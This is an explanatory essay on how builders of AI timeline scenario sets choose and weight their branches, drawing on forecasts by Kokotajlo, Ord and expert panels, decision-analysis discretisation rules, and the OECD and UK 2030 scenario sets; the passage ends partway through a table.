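# Choosing which short, medium, long and plateau timelines AI scenario sets depict

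## What is a timeline branch, and why must scenario builders choose only a few?

AI timeline scenarios describe how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years or decades, and in particular when it might become capable enough to change civilisation. Researchers call AI at that level transformative AI, and one common test is whether it would double the world's rate of technological progress. Governments, research institutes and forecasting groups often publish several scenarios together as a set, so that planners can test a policy against more than one future. Each scenario in a set is a branch, which represents either a range of arrival dates or a particular rate of progress. The arrival date is the year in which AI first crosses a stated threshold. Nobody knows that date, and informed estimates run from next year to the next century. A set has room for only a handful of branches,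 so its builders must choose which parts of that range to depict.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. A scenario describes events in enough detail for a reader to think through the consequences, and it may not give a probability. In forecasting, the closest equivalent is a conditional question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, contrasts asking whether the Democrats will win the next election with asking how a Democratic win would change the chances of a stock market crash. Similarly, the writer of a scenario in which transformative AI arrives in 2028 treats the date as a premise and works out what follows, such as which company gets there first, who is president, and whether anyone has prepared.

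Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true as written, because all the details have to be right at once. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) accepted that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures."

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, that improbable scenarios can still be useful for planning. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They pick contingencies that are plausible, have serious consequences and require preparation, and the RAND researchers want AI forecasts to help planners structure scenarios in the same way. On this view, probability helps planners judge which scenarios are plausible, but it is not enough to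 decide which ones are worth writing.

### Reading a timeline distribution

A timeline distribution spreads probability over the dates when AI might cross a given threshold, including any chance its author gives to AI never crossing it. A good example is the early 2026 distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AI early. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The threshold in this distribution is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

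Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the date by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. His 10th percentile, the date by which he saw a 10% chance of arrival, fell in 2027, and his 90th fell somewhere after 2050. The range between those two percentiles is his 80% interval, which means he gave a one in five chance that the true date lies outside it.

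His median is about three years later than his 10th percentile, and his 90th percentile is more than twenty years later than his median. This distribution is right-skewed, meaning that it rises steeply to an early peak and then falls slowly through a long tail of later dates. Some right skew is hard to avoid, because AI that does not exist yet cannot arrive before today, but there is no limit to how late it can arrive.

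In a right-skewed distribution, the mode usually comes before the median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, lists press articles that confused the two. The Washington Post compared the group's old modal year, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median, the end of 2030. His own median had moved later too, but only from 2028.

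Ord doubts that any single number can represent such a curve. Someone who hears "four years" takes it to mean between three and five, when Kokotajlo meant anything from next year to six presidential terms away, with a fair chance of falling outside that range. Ord's own distribution has the same shape but is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. It forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if it pursued the wrong goals, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

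### How far the forecasters really disagree

Kokotajlo's median is 2030 and Ord's is 2038, but each forecaster's interval includes the other's median. Ord finds the same overlap in 2023 forecasts of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, made by Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same shape, stretched to different lengths. Ord suggests that it would be reasonable for a reader to blend the three into a single distribution.

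*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives three separate probability distributions for the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, and their 90th percentiles were forty years apart. Even so, their percentiles imply that each put at least 40% of the probability between June 2027 and April 2030, so both would consider a story with an arrival date in that period a serious possibility.

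The long tails are due in good part to the forecasters' doubts about their own model. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80% to allow for bottlenecks and other factors the model leaves out. All three distributions also assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. A builder who wants the likely date in a world where governments may intervene has to shift the distributions later, by an amount the forecasters chose not to estimate.

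Larger panels expect later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, and from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Multiplying the two answers gives rough unconditional probabilities of about 20% by 2039,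 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Quoting only the 2050 median leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century.

| Forecaster | Threshold | Median | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 | Forethought |
| Ord, early 2026 | Could take over the world; doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years | Forethought |
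| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | 80% interval: January 2027 to April 2030 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | 80% interval: January 2027 to January 2050 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | 80% interval: June 2027 to October 2070 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI as the institute defines it | 2050, if before 2100 | Middle half: 2039 to 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |

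The thresholds in the table differ, and the choice of threshold alone can move a date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines, was 2116. Readers therefore learn little from a scenario set that predicts "AGI in the 2040s" without giving its threshold.

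Disagreement between people accounts for only part of the spread. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, roughly half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A builder who relied only on the best-informed expert would still have a wide range of dates to cover.

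### Medians that will not stay put

Events of 2026 give some reason to discount the later medians. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Cautious forecasts were more accurate on economic effects. Most forecasters had expected little change in GDP and employment by now, and there has been little. Late dates are therefore less suspect for thresholds that depend on adoption across the economy than for purely technical ones.

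Forecasters who expect AI early have also changed their dates considerably. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. In January 2026 it was later again, at the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his date for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in three months.

A larger jump came in November. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, even on its most aggressive settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large boost from AI by that month. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately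 slows development by much. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even the low end of that range is above the 27% that Kokotajlo gave at the start of the year, and his forecast allowed until the end of 2028.

A set built around the current median may be out of date by the time it is published. Kokotajlo's date moved by over a year in three months, and writing, reviewing and publishing several long scenarios can easily take longer than that.

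"Short" and "long" timelines now refer to shorter periods than they once did, a change Forethought credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with describing. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with "short" timelines expected AGI in perhaps 10 to 20 years and wanted to start preparing because the work could take that long. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years, or even this century. By 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" almost certain by 2030, while many defenders of long timelines spoke of human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, the range previously called short. A "long" branch might thus start in 2050 in a scenario set written in 2020, but in 2036 in one written in 2026, so the label means little without boundary years.

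### The branches and the builder's choice

Four kinds of branch cover most of what a scenario set might include. Transformative AI arrives early in a short branch, later in a medium branch and latest in a long branch. In a plateau branch, or stall, the most capable systems stay at about the same level until the end of the period described. Some sets also have a slowdown branch, where capabilities keep improving but more slowly than the recent trend, which can still lead to transformative AI at a later date.

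Ord's essay divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution into four parts by American presidential term: a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The most likely single year, 2028, falls in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, so the length of the periods affects which branch looks most likely. The last part groups arrivals in 2040 with arrivals in 2090 and doesn't separate out a lasting plateau.

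A builder could cut the same curve into twenty slices, but the limit is usually between three and five stories because each takes work to write and read. Each branch needs a description of the world at its date, and Forethought shows how quickly these worlds diverge. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the ones we know now. By 2035, a burst bubble may have removed the leading companies, China may have built a strong chip industry or invaded Taiwan, and unemployment may have reached double digits. The date doesn't determine any of this, so the writer has to choose, and each alternative could be another story. Four arrival dates combined with two yes-or-no questions, such as whether today's leading company keeps its lead and whether governments regulate, make sixteen stories. Few readers would finish sixteen,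 and planners who wanted to test a policy against each would struggle to keep them apart. Two stories are easy to remember, but they tend to repeat the debate between short and long timelines and leave out the years in between, where much of the probability lies.

Every builder must therefore decide how many branches to write and where on the curve to put them. Some leave a branch out deliberately. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI has been through "winters" before, that another is plausible, and that sustained stagnation would substantially alter the strategic landscape, but they don't develop that scenario because their analysis largely assumes that progress continues.

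The builder must also decide whether to attach probabilities to the branches. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind plans for a short branch without giving it a probability. They are "highly uncertain" about timelines but find powerful AI by 2030 plausible, so they favour safety measures that developers can put in place quickly. Plausibility is enough for that decision, but a funder dividing a budget between early and late arrival needs weights of some kind, and will have to guess them if the set offers none. Published weights can also go out of date, as Kokotajlo's 27% had by November.

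## How can a spread of arrival dates be reduced to three or four branches?

Giving each branch a single date means reducing a continuous timeline distribution to a few points. Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, have long faced this problem in the oil industry. A company deciding whether to drill may have a continuous probability distribution over how much oil a field holds, but its analysts can follow only a few cases through the rest of the calculation. They replace the distribution with a few points and give each a probability weight, a step they call discretisation. For AI timelines, each point becomes the date of a branch and its weight becomes the branch's probability.

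### Equal bins

The most obvious method is to cut the distribution into bins of equal probability. For three branches, the boundaries are the dates by which the chance of arrival reaches one-third and two-thirds. Each bin then needs one date to represent it. This could be the bin's median, which splits its probability in half, or its mean, which is the probability-weighted average of its dates.

With three equal bins, the medians are always near the 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles of the whole curve. The means are harder to find, but analysts can estimate them graphically. *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean* (Bickel, Lake and Lehman, 2011) traces this method to Jim Matheson and colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970.

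In a right-skewed distribution, the choice between a bin's mean and its median matters most in the last bin, where a few very late dates make the mean much later but barely affect the median. Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, tested both on about 2,800 distribution shapes. On the shapes that resembled a timeline curve, with a lower limit and no upper one, the medians of three equal bins understated the variance, a standard measure of spread, by 50% on average. Bin means, with a quarter of the probability in each outer bin and half in the middle one, reproduced the overall mean exactly but still understated the variance by 27%. Some loss is inevitable because giving every date in a bin the same value removes the spread inside the bin.

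### Percentile rules

Other methods skip the bins and use the same percentiles and weights for every distribution. The two best-known rules estimate the mean as follows, where x₁₀ is the 10th percentile and so on:

- Extended Pearson-Tukey: 0.185 x₅ + 0.63 x₅₀ + 0.185 x₉₅
- Swanson's rule: 0.3 x₁₀ + 0.4 x₅₀ + 0.3 x₉₀

The statisticians Egon Pearson and John Tukey published the first formula in 1965. The second comes from a 1972 memo by Roy Swanson at the oil company Exxon. Both were formulas for the mean only. *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables* (Keefer and Bodily, 1983) proposed using the three points and their weights as a stand-in for the whole distribution, which is how a scenario builder would use them.

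A third rule, common in the oil industry, weights the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles by 25%, 50% and 25%. Two consultants, Peter McNamee and John Celona, described it in 1990 as a first approximation for the early stages of an analysis, to be replaced by something more careful. According to Bickel and colleagues, practitioners have widely forgotten that warning.

A branch's weight is easy to mistake for the probability of arrival by its date. Under Swanson's rule, a branch at the 10th percentile carries a weight of 30%, but the probability of arrival by that date is only 10%. The branch in effect represents the earliest 30% of the distribution, and its date is earlier than most of the dates in that range, just as the late branch's date is later than most of the dates it represents. Placing the outer points in the tails helps three points reproduce the spread of the whole curve, but it also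 makes the early and late branches more extreme than a typical early or late arrival.

### Accuracy on skewed curves

The rules are very accurate for well-behaved distributions. Keefer and Bodily tested them on 78 bell-shaped distributions, some symmetric and some lopsided. The extended Pearson-Tukey rule had an average error of 0.02% for the mean and 0.46% for the variance. Swanson's rule had errors of 0.05% and 2.7%. A traditional project-planning formula, which combines the lowest possible, most likely and highest possible values, had an error of 42% for the mean. A scenario builder who picks the earliest conceivable, most likely and latest conceivable dates is using the same method, with the added difficulty that arrival dates have no obvious latest value.

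The results are worse for lognormal distributions, which have a long right tail and describe quantities whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The table lists some of the errors Keefer and Bodily reported, along with the ratio of each curve's 90th percentile to its median, which shows how stretched the curve is.

| 90th percentile ÷ median | Pearson-Tukey: mean | Pearson-Tukey: variance | Swanson: mean | Swanson: variance |
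|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | −0.1% | −6% | −0.5% | −20% |
| 3.6 | −1.5% | −37% | −5% | −60% |
| 6.8 | −8% | −77% | −19% | −90% |

The last row is the most stretched curve they tried. Ord's median wait for transformative AI is 12 years and his 90th percentile is 100 years, a ratio of 8.3. Keefer and Bodily thought it unwise to use any three-point rule on a highly skewed distribution, even to estimate only its mean and variance.

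Many users of Swanson's rule claim more for it than Swanson did. *Swanson's 30-40-30 rule* (Hurst, Brown and Swanson, 2000) recommends it for "modestly skewed distributions". Bickel and colleagues cite an earlier textbook calculation in which it underestimated the mean of very skewed oil-field data by 45%, and they call its direct use on lognormal quantities an unacceptable professional practice. Based on broader tests, Hammond and Bickel favour the extended Pearson-Tukey rule as the best general shortcut among the older ones, but the distributions they tested were also much less skewed than Ord's curve.

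A distribution with two humps causes a different problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks current methods will either produce transformative AI by 2030 or meet an obstacle that takes decades to overcome. The median could easily fall in the trough between the humps, and the extended Pearson-Tukey rule would then give 63% of the weight to a branch set in the period the forecaster considers least likely. Hammond and Bickel advise against using any of the shortcuts on distributions with most of their probability at the two ends, and recommend bin means instead.

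### Ord's percentiles, worked through

Counting from 2026, Ord's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles fall in 2029, 2038 and 2126. Swanson's rule makes those the three branches, with weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, and a mean of

0.3 × 2029 + 0.4 × 2038 + 0.3 × 2126 ≈ 2062.

No branch depicts the mean year, 2062, or any other year between 2038 and 2126, although Ord puts 40% of his probability in that gap. A foundation that intends to spend a fixed sum every year until transformative AI arrives could still use the mean to estimate its total spending, at about 36 times that sum. But the mean doesn't describe a typical outcome, because the late branch accounts for most of it.

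The other methods need percentiles that Ord does not give. The table below takes them from a smooth curve through the three he does give. The curve treats the logarithm of the waiting time as normally distributed on each side of the median, with a wider spread on the late side. It is only an illustration, but it gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, close to the one in five in Ord's Forethought essay. The exact mean arrival date under this curve is 2074.

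| Method | Branch dates | Weights | Mean of the branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal bins, medians | 2030, 2038, 2085 | one third each | 2051 |
| Three equal bins, means | 2030, 2040, 2152 | one third each | 2074 |
| Four equal bins, medians | 2029, 2035, 2046, 2106 | one quarter each | 2054 |
| 25-50-25 | 2029, 2038, 2126 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 2058 |
| Swanson's rule | 2029, 2038, 2126 | 30%, 40%, 30% | 2062 |
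| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 2028, 2038, 2208 | 18.5%, 63%, 18.5% | 2068 |

The methods give nearly the same date for the first branch, and every three-branch version puts the second close to 2038. The date of the last branch varies much more. A story set in 2085 might still involve institutions that people now alive have worked in, but 2208 is about as far from today as the 1840s are. Using four equal bins instead of three gives the set a story in 2046, while the three-branch versions have none between 2040 and 2085.

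For a lognormal quantity, Bickel and colleagues recommend applying Swanson's rule to the logarithms and then converting back, which removes nearly all the error. This helps little here because Ord's curve is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. His median is four times his 10th percentile, and his 90th percentile is more than eight times his median. The corrected mean is about 2064, ten years earlier than the fitted curve's mean.

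UT Austin's *New research provides guidance to practitioners for selecting a discrete approximation method*, which summarises later work by Hammond and Bickel, reports that the choice of method is important even when the underlying distribution is inexact. The table supports this, since different methods produce means 23 years apart from the same set of guesses. But the guesses matter too, especially in the tail. If Ord had put his 90th percentile at 80 years instead of 100, Swanson's mean would fall by six years, whereas moving his 10th percentile by a year changes it by less than four months. The mean therefore depends most on the 90th percentile, for which there is least evidence.

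### A chance of "never"

Ord's three percentiles leave open whether the last tenth of his probability includes some chance that transformative AI never arrives. If it does, the distribution has no finite mean, because "never" amounts to an infinite wait and even a 1% chance of an infinite wait makes the average infinite. Swanson's rule would still give 2062, because it ignores everything beyond the 90th percentile, but that figure would no longer estimate a mean. The more exact technique of choosing points to match the mean, the variance and several further statistics would also fail, because it works only when those statistics are finite.

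Percentiles can still be used when a forecast includes some chance of "never", but the rules for choosing and weighting branches can behave oddly. If the chance of "never" is 9%, the 90th percentile is still a date, and a set built by Swanson's rule has no branch for "never". If the chance is 11%, the 90th percentile is itself "never", and the rule gives that branch a weight of 30%. The extended Pearson-Tukey rule has the same flaw, with the jump at 5%. Such chances are plausible, since the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert left a 20% chance that the panel would not agree that AGI exists before 2100.

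A builder can fix this by giving "never" its own branch and probability, then discretising the rest. Suppose the builder gives "never" 10% and uses Ord's percentiles for the worlds where transformative AI does arrive. Swanson's rule then produces four branches: 2029 with 27%, 2038 with 36%, 2126 with 27%, and "never" with 10%. The mean of 2062 now applies only if transformative AI arrives. The overall median moves later, to about 2041 on the fitted curve, because half of the total probability is reached later when a tenth of it has no date.

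### Moving the boundaries

A builder can also fix the bin boundaries first and then calculate how much probability falls in each bin. Ord divided Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution this way by presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

Someone who wants three branches instead of four has to join two neighbouring periods, and there are three ways to do it.

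| Periods joined | Early branch | Middle branch | Late branch | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term and next | 63% | 13% | 24% | Early |
| Next term and the one after | 28% | 48% | 24% | Middle |
| Third term and everything later | 28% | 35% | 37% | Late |

Each choice makes a different branch the largest, although Kokotajlo's opinion is the same in all three rows. A headline saying he "considers late arrival the most likely scenario" would be accurate for the last row but badly misleading about his views.

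Even in the original division, the next term looks more likely than the current one partly because it is longer. The current term had about three years left when he made the forecast, so its 28% came to more than 9% a year, while the next term's 35% came to just under 9% a year. Dividing each branch's probability by its length removes this effect, except for an open-ended last branch, which has no fixed length. Readers need the boundary years as well as the percentages to interpret these figures. Sets that describe a single fixed year avoid date boundaries but need similar boundaries between rates of progress.

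Boundaries set at fixed dates are easier to maintain than boundaries set at a forecast's median. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Lifland's median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. A scenario set that split his distribution at the median would have had to move its boundary by about a year and a half, and perhaps rewrite a story whose arrival date was now on the wrong side. A set with a boundary fixed at January 2033 could have kept its stories and published new weights.

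### Preserving the statistics or covering the decisions

Most tests of these methods measure how well a few points reproduce a distribution's mean and variance. This suits an oil company that will feed the points into a financial model. But a scenario set is usually meant to show planners the situations in which they would need to act differently, and a method can be good for one of these purposes and bad for the other.

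Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from plan to real influence, and that there is a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving first. A reader who had only the three Swanson branches would put that chance at 30%, because only the 2029 branch falls within the five years. For a project lasting eleven years, the reader would underestimate the chance, and by a larger margin. The branches still imply 30%, but the true chance is nearly half because the median is twelve years.

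Keefer and Bodily also measured this kind of error, as the largest gap between the true chance of falling below some value and the chance that the points imply. The ranking reverses on this measure. The extended Pearson-Tukey rule, which they found most accurate for the mean and variance, can be wrong by up to 31.5 percentage points, Swanson's rule by up to 20, and the medians of five equal bins by up to only 10. By the same calculation, the medians of three equal bins can be wrong by up to about 17 points. Bin medians therefore suit readers who want to know how likely AI is to arrive before a given date, even though they preserve a distribution's spread poorly.

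When a decision "switches" at some critical value, Keefer and Bodily advise the analyst to draw the whole curve and then choose points that represent the region around that value well. For AI timelines, the critical values are often lead times. For a funder choosing between grants that pay off within a year or two, in five years or in ten, the natural boundaries are 2031 and 2036. On the curve fitted to Ord's percentiles, the three bins would hold about 21%, 22% and 57% of the probability. The bins should be unequal for this funder. Arrival in 2060 and arrival in 2110 both leave time for every grant to pay off, so a separate branch for each would not change any choice. Arrival in 2030 and arrival in 2034 need separate branches because the five-year grants would pay off in time only if AI arrived in 2034.

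A planner with different choices would need different branches. An electricity company building power stations to last forty years would want to split the 57%, and might not care about the boundary at 2031. Presidential terms make good boundaries for someone whose plans depend on who is in the White House. Each planner sets boundaries where their actions would change, before considering whether some branches deserve extra attention because effort achieves more there.

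The drawback of unequal bins is that readers may assume three stories of similar length are equally likely. Publishing the weights solves most of that problem, provided readers don't then plan only for the most likely branch. Ord warns against doing so with Kokotajlo's 35% term, because it would mean giving up the hedge against an earlier arrival and the opportunities a later one would bring.

### A story is one point in its bin

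Whichever method the builder uses, the probability applies to the whole bin, not to the story written for it. If arrival in the current presidential term has a probability of 28%, a story that has AI reach the threshold in a particular month has only about one thirty-sixth of that, or 0.8%. If the story adds ten more details, such as which company gets there first and how Beijing responds, and each is 80% likely given the others, the probability of the whole story falls below 0.1%. This is no reason to fault the builder, because any equally detailed story about those years would be about as unlikely.

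In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that *AI 2027* aimed to be the most plausible story its team could write at that level of detail.

Giving a story's percentile instead of a probability can avoid confusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly what "an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". This means that about one future in five moves at least as fast as the story, not that the story itself has a one in five chance of coming true.

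A builder can mark the position of a whole set in the same way. The AI Futures Project charts its team's probability distributions for when software engineering will be fully automated, with a bracket showing the timelines of the five plans in its *AI 2040*. Readers can see how much of each curve lies outside the bracket, which they could not learn from the stories alone.

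## What changes when a set describes one fixed year instead of arrival dates?

Many official scenario sets describe several versions of one fixed year, often 2030, instead of giving arrival dates. The versions differ in how capable AI has become by then. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026), for instance, presents four versions of the 2030 job market that combine different rates of AI progress with different levels of workforce readiness.

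A fixed year suits governments because a department can test one policy against every scenario without allowing for different dates. Scenario builders also don't have to agree on what counts as AGI. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) advises policymakers not to fixate on that threshold, because it has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before reaching it.

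### From dates to levels

Imagine a grid of probabilities. Each row is a capability threshold, from finishing a day's programming unaided up to outperforming experts at everything. Each column is a year, and each cell holds the chance that AI will have crossed that threshold by then. A timeline distribution is a single row, because it follows one threshold through the years. A fixed-year set is a single column. If AI never loses abilities it has gained, the two are related as follows:

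P(AI is at level L or above in 2030) = P(AI first reaches level L in or before 2030).

The column therefore uses only one number from each row. With a 2031 horizon, the branches in which transformative AI exists would share the 21% that Ord's fitted curve gives to arrival by then. The branches without it would share the other 79%, which covers arrival in 2032, arrival in 2060 and no arrival at all. The horizon year affects these shares just as a bin boundary does, and moving it to 2036 would raise the 21% to 43%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI later than Ord expects transformative AI, so at least four-fifths of the probability in that forecast lies beyond a 2030 horizon.

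### The OECD's four branches

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published a fixed-year set in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four levels that AI might have reached by 2030:

- In Progress Stalls, the best systems closely resemble those of 2025, although more people use them.
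- In Progress Slows, AI is a useful assistant that can handle well-defined tasks lasting hours or days.
- In Progress Continues, it completes many professional projects that would take a person a month.
- In Progress Accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks.

Each branch has a historical precedent. For the stall, it is airliners, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. For the slowdown, it is antibiotics, where discoveries became rarer once researchers had used up the easy ones. The other precedents are computer chips, which kept doubling in power for five decades, and DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially.

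To make the branches more concrete, the OECD team extrapolated a measure from METR. It records the longest tasks that AI completes successfully half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. For software engineering, the starting figure was 137 minutes, and it had been doubling about every seven months. (The text also gives a figure of 217 minutes, which looks like a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.)

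| Branch | Rule | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Web navigation tasks, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Plateau at double the observed length | 4 hours | 4 minutes |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 1 hour |
| Continues | Doublings continue at the current rate | 24 days | 14 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month | Over a month |

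The software figures are easy to reproduce. From late 2025 to mid-2030 is about 56 months, enough for eight doublings at seven months each, and 137 minutes doubled eight times is about 35,000 minutes, or 24 days. Under the slowdown rule, the number of months needed for n doublings is

7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.3,

so 56 months allows about 4.7 doublings, which gives 58 hours. Even in the slowdown branch, then, AI handles software tasks about 25 times as long as in 2025.

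The days in the table are 24 hours long. A 24-day task would take a person about 584 hours, or more than three months at 40 hours a week, so Progress Continues is more demanding than its summary suggests. The one-month cap also counts every hour of a calendar month. Hobbs and colleagues don't extrapolate past it because they assume the measure stops being a useful guide to capability beyond that length. On scientific questions, where task length had been doubling every two and a half months, even the slowdown branch exceeds the cap.

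The team also rated each branch on nine abilities, using an OECD scale on which 5 is roughly human level. The scores for Progress Stalls are identical to the OECD's assessment of AI in late 2024.

| Ability | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
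| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scale is coarse. The stall and the slowdown differ by one point on four abilities and not at all on the other five, although the software tasks AI can complete are about 13 times as long in the slowdown. But the scores show that AI's abilities are uneven, which a single arrival date cannot. None of the four branches reaches AGI, which the paper defines as at least a 5 on every ability, because robots lag. AGI appears only in a variation on Progress Accelerates, one of eight variations in the set. In another, Forgetful AI, progress continues but AI remains poor at learning after its release, which limits its social skills and problem solving.

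### Turning the levels back into dates

The team calls the 10% rule behind Progress Accelerates "relatively arbitrary". The doubling times form a geometric series, so if each takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings fits into 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, and the curve reaches infinity in 2031. A modest change in the percentage can therefore move the branch by years. Hobbs and colleagues calculated when AI would reach the Progress Accelerates level at other rates.

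| Change in each doubling | AI reaches the Progress Accelerates level |
|---|---|
| 30% faster | 2027 |
| 10% faster | 2030 |
| 3% faster | 2034 |
| No change | 2037 |

These are arrival dates, so Progress Continues also describes arrival in 2037 if the trend lasts that long. The team warns that energy and other limits could slow progress after 2030.

All four dates are consistent with a threshold about twenty doublings above the late-2025 level. At the slowdown rule's pace, twenty doublings would take more than three centuries. The rule was only meant to cover the years to 2030, so this is not a forecast, but it does mean that two branches with large gains by 2030 can imply arrival dates centuries apart.

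### What the OECD's experts expected

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities, citing the uncertainty about AI's future, and they don't claim that their branches cover every plausible outcome. They report the views of the experts they consulted, including nine computer scientists and roboticists they interviewed. When asked what they expected by 2030, the experts described levels of performance that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, including Progress Accelerates for some and a stall for some.

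This is a reason to give the two middle branches more than half the probability, but it doesn't establish how much more. The experts had little confidence in their predictions, and the paper only includes information up to October 2025. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have since moved their dates much earlier.

The interviewers also asked when, if ever, AI with little or no human input would exceed human performance on most relevant abilities. The paper doesn't give a distribution of these arrival dates. It reports only that some experts expected slow progress to 2030 and the Progress Accelerates level in a later decade, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. In a set that ends in 2030, both views could fall into the same branch.

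### The UK's five scenarios

The UK set of June 2026 starts from six "critical uncertainties", which are factors that are both important for the future of AI and hard to predict:

- capability
- distribution and model access, meaning how many companies and countries compete at the frontier and who can use their systems
- security, which covers both loss of control and malicious use
- adoption
- labour displacement
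- global cooperation

The method dates from 2023, when the Government Office for Science gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes for 2030, making 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other eliminated the implausible and incoherent combinations and left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. For 2026, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. It also rewrote all five scenarios, replacing one with a new scenario.

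Each story has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. A high score can be bad news, since a 5 for displacement means AI replaces many workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
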